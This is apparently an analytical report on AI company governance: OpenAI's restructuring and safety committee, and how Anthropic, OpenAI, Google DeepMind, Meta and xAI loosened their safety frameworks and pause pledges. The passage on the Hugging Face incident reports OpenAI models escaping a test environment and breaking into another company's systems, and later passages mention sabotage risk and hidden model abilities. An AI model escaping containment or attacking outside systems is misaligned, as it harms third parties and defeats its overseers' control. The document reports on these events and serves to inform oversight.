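Whether the Foundation got a good deal for giving up the caps depends on how much OpenAI pays out over its lifetime. Suppose, with an invented figure, that everyone would have reached their caps once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion, and that the Foundation would have received 2 percent up to that point and everything after it. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion, the Foundation would get $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the Foundation would get about $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The new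 terms are better for the Foundation if total payouts stay below about $1.3 trillion, and worse if they go higher. The public therefore loses most if AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company before it, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the cap for.

The right to more shares narrows this gap by an unknown amount. It is a warrant that pays out if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 price would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, even when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The old terms also rewarded the nonprofit if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but they set no deadline.

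Investors did not get everything in the December plan. SoftBank approved its funding even though the nonprofit stayed in control, so the funding cannot have depended on removing the nonprofit from control. The profit caps and the nonprofit's claim on AGI disappeared for good. Even *Not For Private Gain* concedes that the claim on AGI would have been hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

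The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's power over directors and its authority over safety. They also made the new company adopt OpenAI's Charter, including its promise to help a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got." This helps explain why the promise stayed on OpenAI's website. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so according to Not For Private Gain, it does not legally bind the company.

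OpenAI may already have been open to giving the nonprofit the power over directors that the officials wanted. In February 2025, while Elon Musk was trying to buy OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would help it fend off a hostile takeover.

### Who can overrule the company

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". On everything else, including lobbying, they may weigh profit against the mission, like the directors of any public benefit corporation.

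The Foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members. In October 2025 the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. If the company's directors neglected safety, the Foundation's directors would mostly have to remove themselves. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

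The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only the Foundation, as critics note in the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the first year under the agreement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

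Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Christiano is a member. The committee can require extra precautions and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the Foundation and the company to make a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right". OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as safety and security. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the committee's job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health.

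### How the committee has used its power

When OpenAI announced the new structure, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Some evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback from the company.

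The committee's requests to delay models are the best evidence that part of the old structure still works. The committee met less resistance than the board did in 2023, perhaps because a delay is a much smaller demand than a new chief executive. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The requests may predate the October 2025 agreement, since the committee's authority goes back to September 2024. No public record shows the committee blocking a release outright.

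OpenAI has held models back more recently, but without publicly crediting the committee. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, while it strengthened its safeguards. It does not mention the committee. Later that September, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company. The committee may have played a part in either decision, but outsiders cannot tell.

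In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before that attack, agents had crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers on July 4, and the company had patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the committee is supposed to oversee decisions like these, and reports finding no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

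The committee's most clearly defined power, to halt a release, would not have prevented this accident, because it happened during testing. The committee can also require precautions during development, but to do that it has to know what is happening inside the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign of dedicated staff to help them, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. When asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Because the question was about research, his answer is not quite an admission that the Foundation has stopped overseeing the company, but it fits poorly with an agreement that gives the Foundation the final say on safety.

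### The lawsuit and the share offering

Kolter and Taylor were testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, one of OpenAI's founding donors, claimed that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had helped by investing $10 billion in 2023. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject his claims. It found that he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported, and the judge dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment on that ground. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

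The jurors answered only questions about timing, as the verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows, so the verdict left open whether OpenAI's transformation was compatible with the purpose for which it took its donors' money. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless said that the jurors had found Musk's case to be "stories, not facts" and that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization", according to the Daily Journal. Musk announced that he would appeal. For now the attorneys general are better placed than Musk to enforce the purpose of those donations, because they have a signed agreement and can go to court over it. Bonta's office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

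OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public. *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company was already considering a delay until 2027 because technology stocks were volatile. In September Altman ruled out 2026, saying that OpenAI had safety and alignment work to do and that he was happy to do it as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). He may well have meant it, but OpenAI already had a financial reason to wait, so the delay is weak evidence that it gave up money for safety. Anthropic, which has a separate trust to appoint most of its directors, went ahead with its own offering in November.

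A public offering could weaken the limits that the attorneys general saved. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its power over directors and that the committee would keep its contract. Selling new shares would also shrink the Foundation's 26 percent stake, which could make it easier for other shareholders to remove a director without the Foundation's support. If removal takes two thirds of all shares, about 90 percent of the shares outside the Foundation would have to vote for it at the current stake. If the stake fell to 15 percent, 78 percent would be enough.

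## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, mainly because it did not expect its rivals to pause too. Its own board could rewrite the promise because it was only a company policy. OpenAI's limits on profit were harder to remove because they were part of its legal structure, which gave two attorneys general grounds to defend them.

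### The promise and its exceptions

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework that any AI company published. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was enough for the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them later. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

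The first version of the policy had one narrow exception, quoted by GovAI, under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless someone stopped it, and where AI could help stop it.

The exception in version 2, from October 2024, was much wider. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary competitor rushing ahead could trigger it. The competitor had to move first, because the justification was that Anthropic would then add little risk. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

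Anthropic also loosened smaller parts of the policy. Version 2 extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that the shorter interval rushed the work. The latest round had been three days late. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited that promise in 2023 when a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause.

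### A narrower security standard

Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. One part blocks misuse, mainly with classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. The other part protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers.

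On May 14, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements. The standard already didn't require Anthropic to be able to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and every insider working for a state. For example, the standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to prevent a highly skilled engineer from stealing a model for money.

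Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards.

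Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people had thought the standard covered even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access. He thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. So if the standard did cover those employees, Anthropic would have needed more time, and the amendment let it meet the standard without waiting.

In the same month, however, Anthropic was cautious about the threshold. It activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

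### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

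| | Version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Industry-wide recommendation in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, subject to the competitor clause | Delay in two specified competitive situations | A strong argument for safety, preferably with outsiders judging it |
| Theft by states | Stronger security at ASL-4, never clearly defined | Keep ASL-3 security and research stronger methods | Security that state-level attackers could not easily defeat |
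| AI that does AI research | A case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Research, monitoring and published reports once AI doubles the pace of progress | A strong argument that states, insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |
| Help for novices making biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that the model adds little to the danger |

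As GovAI notes, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic says the old policy aimed to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, whereas the risk that matters to society is the total from all developers. In effect, it has moved from the absolute reading of "stays careful" toward the comparative one. It does promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

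Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows. In the second situation, every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument for safety, and Anthropic commits to matching them before it proceeds.

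These commitments don't cover a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of two rivals, one careful and one careless. The first commitment doesn't apply because the lead is too short, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. Anthropic could therefore go ahead without breaking either commitment, even though the temptation to cut corners is strongest in this kind of race.

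Anthropic also raised its threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, the first threshold was a model that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it did some of what the lower threshold would have required. But it no longer has to show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level when a model reaches the lower threshold.

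Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) defines the remaining threshold more exactly. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. An actual or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold if automated research is plausibly the cause. If computing power and better methods would normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it about 81 times more effective.

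Under the second route, AI could make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, and the threshold might still not be reached. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI made up the difference. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace would be unchanged. It explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and in this case progress might continue at a steady rate.

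Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on December 2. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its public share offering in November, but did not identify the part.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that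 appoints most of the directors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists weaknesses in its own assessment of misalignment, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments", but says it will grade its progress and try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished the system in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. This is some evidence that a company will work toward a goal even without a penalty for missing it, though Anthropic had chosen a goal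 it was moderately confident of reaching.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model is past the threshold. Since April 2026, however, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic also promised a "significant effort" to match any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own, if the safeguard would cost Anthropic no more than it costs the rival. This commits Anthropic to a small race to the top, but not to delaying a model while it catches up.

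### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) began its explanation of the rewrite by crediting the old policy with pushing the company to build better classifiers. Karnofsky doubts that the company would have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like that policy. He believes a requirement works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as this one turned out to be, and he thinks the requirements for the next levels were not achievable.

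One problem was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

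Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But uncertain results persuaded few people, and the political mood in the United States had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused alone in these conditions, most people would have seen it as crying wolf.

Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest security requirements by itself. It cited the research institute RAND, which wrote that its top security level, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But version 3.0 recommends roughly SL4, one level lower, for the whole industry, and RAND's remark about SL5 does not show that SL4 is impossible. Karnofsky's argument is more relevant. He sees no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers in the time Anthropic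 might have, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar. By this account, Anthropic could have kept its old promise, but Karnofsky thought it should not accept such a pause or such restrictions while others carried on.

The promise to pause also created the pressure Karnofsky described to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and admitting that they had would have obliged the company to stop for a long time. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic can be more honest about the danger without that obligation.

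Anthropic could instead keep the penalty and let someone else make the judgment. It says no well-established organizations do this kind of review yet, and GovAI replies that the company could help create them by promising to use them. Anthropic also still has some incentive not to declare that a model has passed the AI research threshold, because doing so can expose it to a compulsory outside review. That incentive should be weaker than before, since a review is far less burdensome than a pause.

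### Whether it was ever a promise

Critics of the change mostly accept that Anthropic should not have paused simply because an old document required it. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right. But he objects that Anthropic benefited from a promise it was not going to keep. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Odysseus to the mast, and some saying they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers.

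In the 2023 exchange with the critic, Hubinger wrote that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. He has since said that he was describing where the policy drew its lines, not claiming that they would never move. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom thezvi quotes, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the policy's apparent firmness to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules.

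Two Anthropic employees concede part of this. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas writes that the early text and many employees' statements presented "a much more ironclad view" than was justified, and includes himself among those who showed poor judgment.

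The more general objection is that a company cannot commit itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could not change its policy that easily, since the revision took him about a year of effort. The record supports him up to a point, because the old policy did make Anthropic build safeguards it might otherwise have neglected. But Anthropic kept the promise mainly to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it, and that motive was strong enough to produce some expensive classifiers but not a pause of several years. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes public anger as the enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky would like people to judge such changes on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself, but that would make the next promise even easier to revise.

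In a second post, thezvi objects that the new policy mostly requires Anthropic to make a good argument and lets Anthropic decide what counts as one. GovAI also worries about Anthropic assessing itself, but views the policy more favorably. Its researchers began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive as they studied it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier lab published in a structured way.

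GovAI still thinks that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting to such risks in a report will cause less alarm than pausing. It adds that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved a little in that direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to produce a policy framework on how fast AI research should go.

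### Lessons learned and competitive pressure

Anthropic's written commitment certainly weakened when it dropped its promise to pause, even though it kept all its existing safeguards. Imagining Anthropic without rivals helps show how much competition contributed to that decision.

A lab with no rivals would still find its tests ambiguous, and that lesson is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds. But if the lab could not tell whether its model was dangerous, it could hold the model back until the laboratory trial was finished. It could also wait for better security before building models that states would want to steal. Slow government action would matter less too, since Anthropic wanted governments' help largely to bind other developers.

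Some of Karnofsky's reasons would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. Even a monopolist loses revenue by pausing, so it would still prefer not to find that its model is dangerous. He also worries that Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights and may have neglected ordinary security work that protects against many kinds of attack. That could happen at any company with a rigid rule.

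These lessons explain why Anthropic changed its thresholds and stopped listing exact safeguards years in advance, but not why it stopped promising to wait. Anthropic justifies that change on the premise that others will not wait. In version 3.0, it attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

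Anthropic would say that it fears losing its influence over safety, not its revenue. But the two fears are hard to separate in a company that pays for its safety research by selling frontier models. So the change counts as erosion, though not necessarily as bad faith. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and according to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something similar in January 2025. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have been reacting to one rival's launch or one funding round.

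The old competitor clause let Anthropic cross a threshold only after a rival had done so without safeguards, and Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception, and says this would not obviously have been wrong. But as thezvi observes, Anthropic is now willing to cross first. This goes further than the marginal-risk argument that justified the old exception, because Anthropic could hardly claim that its model added little to the existing danger if nobody else had one like it.

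Since February 2026 Anthropic has strengthened some rules by giving the trust a say over outside reviews and requiring itself to disclose when it removes information from a public Risk Report. It has also loosened a rule on internal openness. The complete report must now go to 200 employees, where previously it had to go to all staff with regular clearance. Overall, Anthropic has strengthened its promises to explain itself and weakened the ones that could have stopped it from building or releasing a model. This is roughly what one would expect if competition determined which promises lasted.

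Anthropic can still choose to pause. Version 3.1 added a statement that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even when no commitment requires it. In November 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported.

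## Have other labs weakened their safety policies?

Other labs besides Anthropic have loosened their promises. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI have all revised their published safety frameworks. The newer versions generally cover more dangers but give the companies more room to go ahead despite them.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including persuasion. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only the upper two levels. A model reaches "High" if it makes a known kind of severe harm much more likely, for instance by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create a new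 kind of threat, for instance by planning and carrying out novel cyberattacks on well-defended targets. Such a model needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. Without them, outsiders can't as easily see when a model is approaching High, but OpenAI still promises to publish its test results for major releases.

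Removing persuasion matters more, because the framework no longer sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards. OpenAI now relies on investigating influence operations and on rules for users, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products. It argues that many of these problems need solutions from society as a whole, and that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also tracks only harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes most slow harms, such as declining trust in elections.

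Five months later, Google DeepMind released a new framework that covered manipulation. If research had clearly supported OpenAI's change, its closest rivals should have reached a similar conclusion. But OpenAI did not cite competition as a reason, so the change is weak evidence that commercial pressure eroded its safety commitments.

OpenAI also changed how it tests its models. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, can bring out abilities that a model does not normally show. The 2023 framework called for tests on versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. OpenAI now tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how it might test a model whose weights it plans to release. It reasons that tests should reflect the access an attacker is likely to have. That makes sense for a customer who can only send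 requests to OpenAI's servers, but not for a thief who has copied the weights and can fine-tune them.

In a footnote, OpenAI adds that if it fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below High, the new version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. This avoids repeating work on nearly identical models, but OpenAI may look for a jump only if it already suspects one.

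### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2023 framework had no competitor clause. The new one lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. The company must:

1. confirm rigorously that this has happened;
2. judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
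3. acknowledge the change publicly;
4. keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's October 2024 exception was looser than OpenAI's because it did not require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival and could apply before the rival had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic promised to press the US government to act, and OpenAI did not.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and doing so quietly would break the third condition. But rivals can also affect its decisions through the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff that judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Under the framework, the group bases that judgment partly on the risk that other companies' models already pose and on how well those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply to this judgment, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already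 dangerous, without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarize or redact it, so outsiders might never learn that this had happened.

### The first Critical model

In April 2025, OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It expected to update its framework before any model reached that level.

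On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By then, it had halted some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It continued with smaller runs and with the parts of the Astra work that met new security requirements. It restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

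Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI could reasonably say that the security requirements it described in August were the missing standard, and that work that met them could resume. But it wrote those requirements while already developing the model they covered, and it judged for itself whether it had met them. The promise slowed development but never completely stopped it.

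Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. OpenAI apparently had not published the new version by early December. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release, and twelve days later its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry. The new version may be stricter than the 2025 one, since OpenAI now demands stronger monitoring and evidence of alignment during training.

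### Vaguer wording at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind published version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework on February 4, 2025, the day Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance. Williams and colleagues found a new clause in it, under which Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that sentence in version 3, published in September 2025, but the framework still allows the company to adjust its security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

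*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) dates the first competitor provision to version 3 instead, but agrees that version 3 has one. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, compared 12 companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the table gives some of the changes the researchers found.

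| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind's safety case, its argument that a model is safe | Google DeepMind will update it | Google DeepMind may update it "if deemed necessary" |
| Who oversees safety at Google DeepMind | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
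| Outside testing of xAI's safeguards | xAI commits to it | xAI may give outside testers unredacted documents |
| xAI's contact with law enforcement | xAI will notify it immediately | xAI may notify it |

xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds in its February 2025 draft from the final version that August. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A company that keeps only the limits it has not yet reached would behave in just this way. But the thresholds were in a draft, so xAI had not fully committed itself to them.

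Anthropic published long arguments for its changes, but neither of these companies explained theirs, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had learned something, simplified their public documents or weakened their standards. The companies may also have been cautious for legal reasons, since detailed promises can expose them to liability. The new wording is equally hard to enforce whichever explanation is correct.

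### What happens when several labs compare themselves

Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two labs released models in the same week, and either model could guide a terrorist through making a dangerous virus, each lab could argue that the attack would have happened without its model. Neither model would then be critical by Meta's definition.

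Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a case in which a miner works in five asbestos mines and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say the miner would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, which gives AI companies a commercial reason not to rely on this argument.

Competitor clauses can also compound the risk when several labs use them. In a hypothetical example, five labs have equally capable models, and each receives 200 dangerous requests. Four labs block 95 percent of them and the fifth blocks half, so 140 requests get through. If the four labs weaken their safeguards and block only 55 percent, 460 get through. The four labs are still safer than the fifth, as OpenAI's fourth condition requires, but more than three times as many dangerous requests succeed.

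The usual defense, that attackers would have gone to the careless lab anyway, works only if attackers know which model is weakest and can easily switch to it. In that case, all 1,000 requests would have gone there from the start, and 500 would have succeeded whatever the other labs did. Williams and colleagues question both conditions, because an attacker may stick with the best-known model. The defense also assumes that two unsafe models are no more useful together than one, which they think is even less likely. It fails almost completely for loss of control, because if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its makers' control, a second model like it roughly doubles the danger.

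In the invented example, OpenAI's second condition should prevent it from lowering its safeguards, because the overall risk would clearly rise. But to estimate that risk, OpenAI would need to know how well its rivals' safeguards work, which it can hardly judge from outside, and how many attackers use each model.

### Pause pledges and the 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the most direct claim that the whole industry has backed down. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

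The institute campaigns against superintelligence and launched the Statement on Superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and one of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, signed it. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

But its claim about the pledges does not depend on the grades, and it is mostly right. Anthropic's change is documented. "Weakened" describes OpenAI's change better than "voided", because OpenAI added a competitor clause but kept its promise to halt at Critical. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid. Stelling and colleagues found that the promises to pause in most frameworks include hedges such as "may consider".

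The leading labs have since said they would accept a pause under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one too. But well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would all have to stop at once, on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three labs offered to pause first. These conditional offers are a poor substitute for a unilateral commitment, though they could matter if governments arranged such a deal.

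The SaferAI study and the index rank the companies similarly, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and xAI well behind.

| Company | SaferAI's score for its framework | 2026 index grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | F |

The two columns measure different things. SaferAI scored only the written frameworks, on 65 criteria, while the index also covers areas such as research, whistleblowing and actual harms. SaferAI checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was well designed or kept. It scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company dropped its promise to pause.

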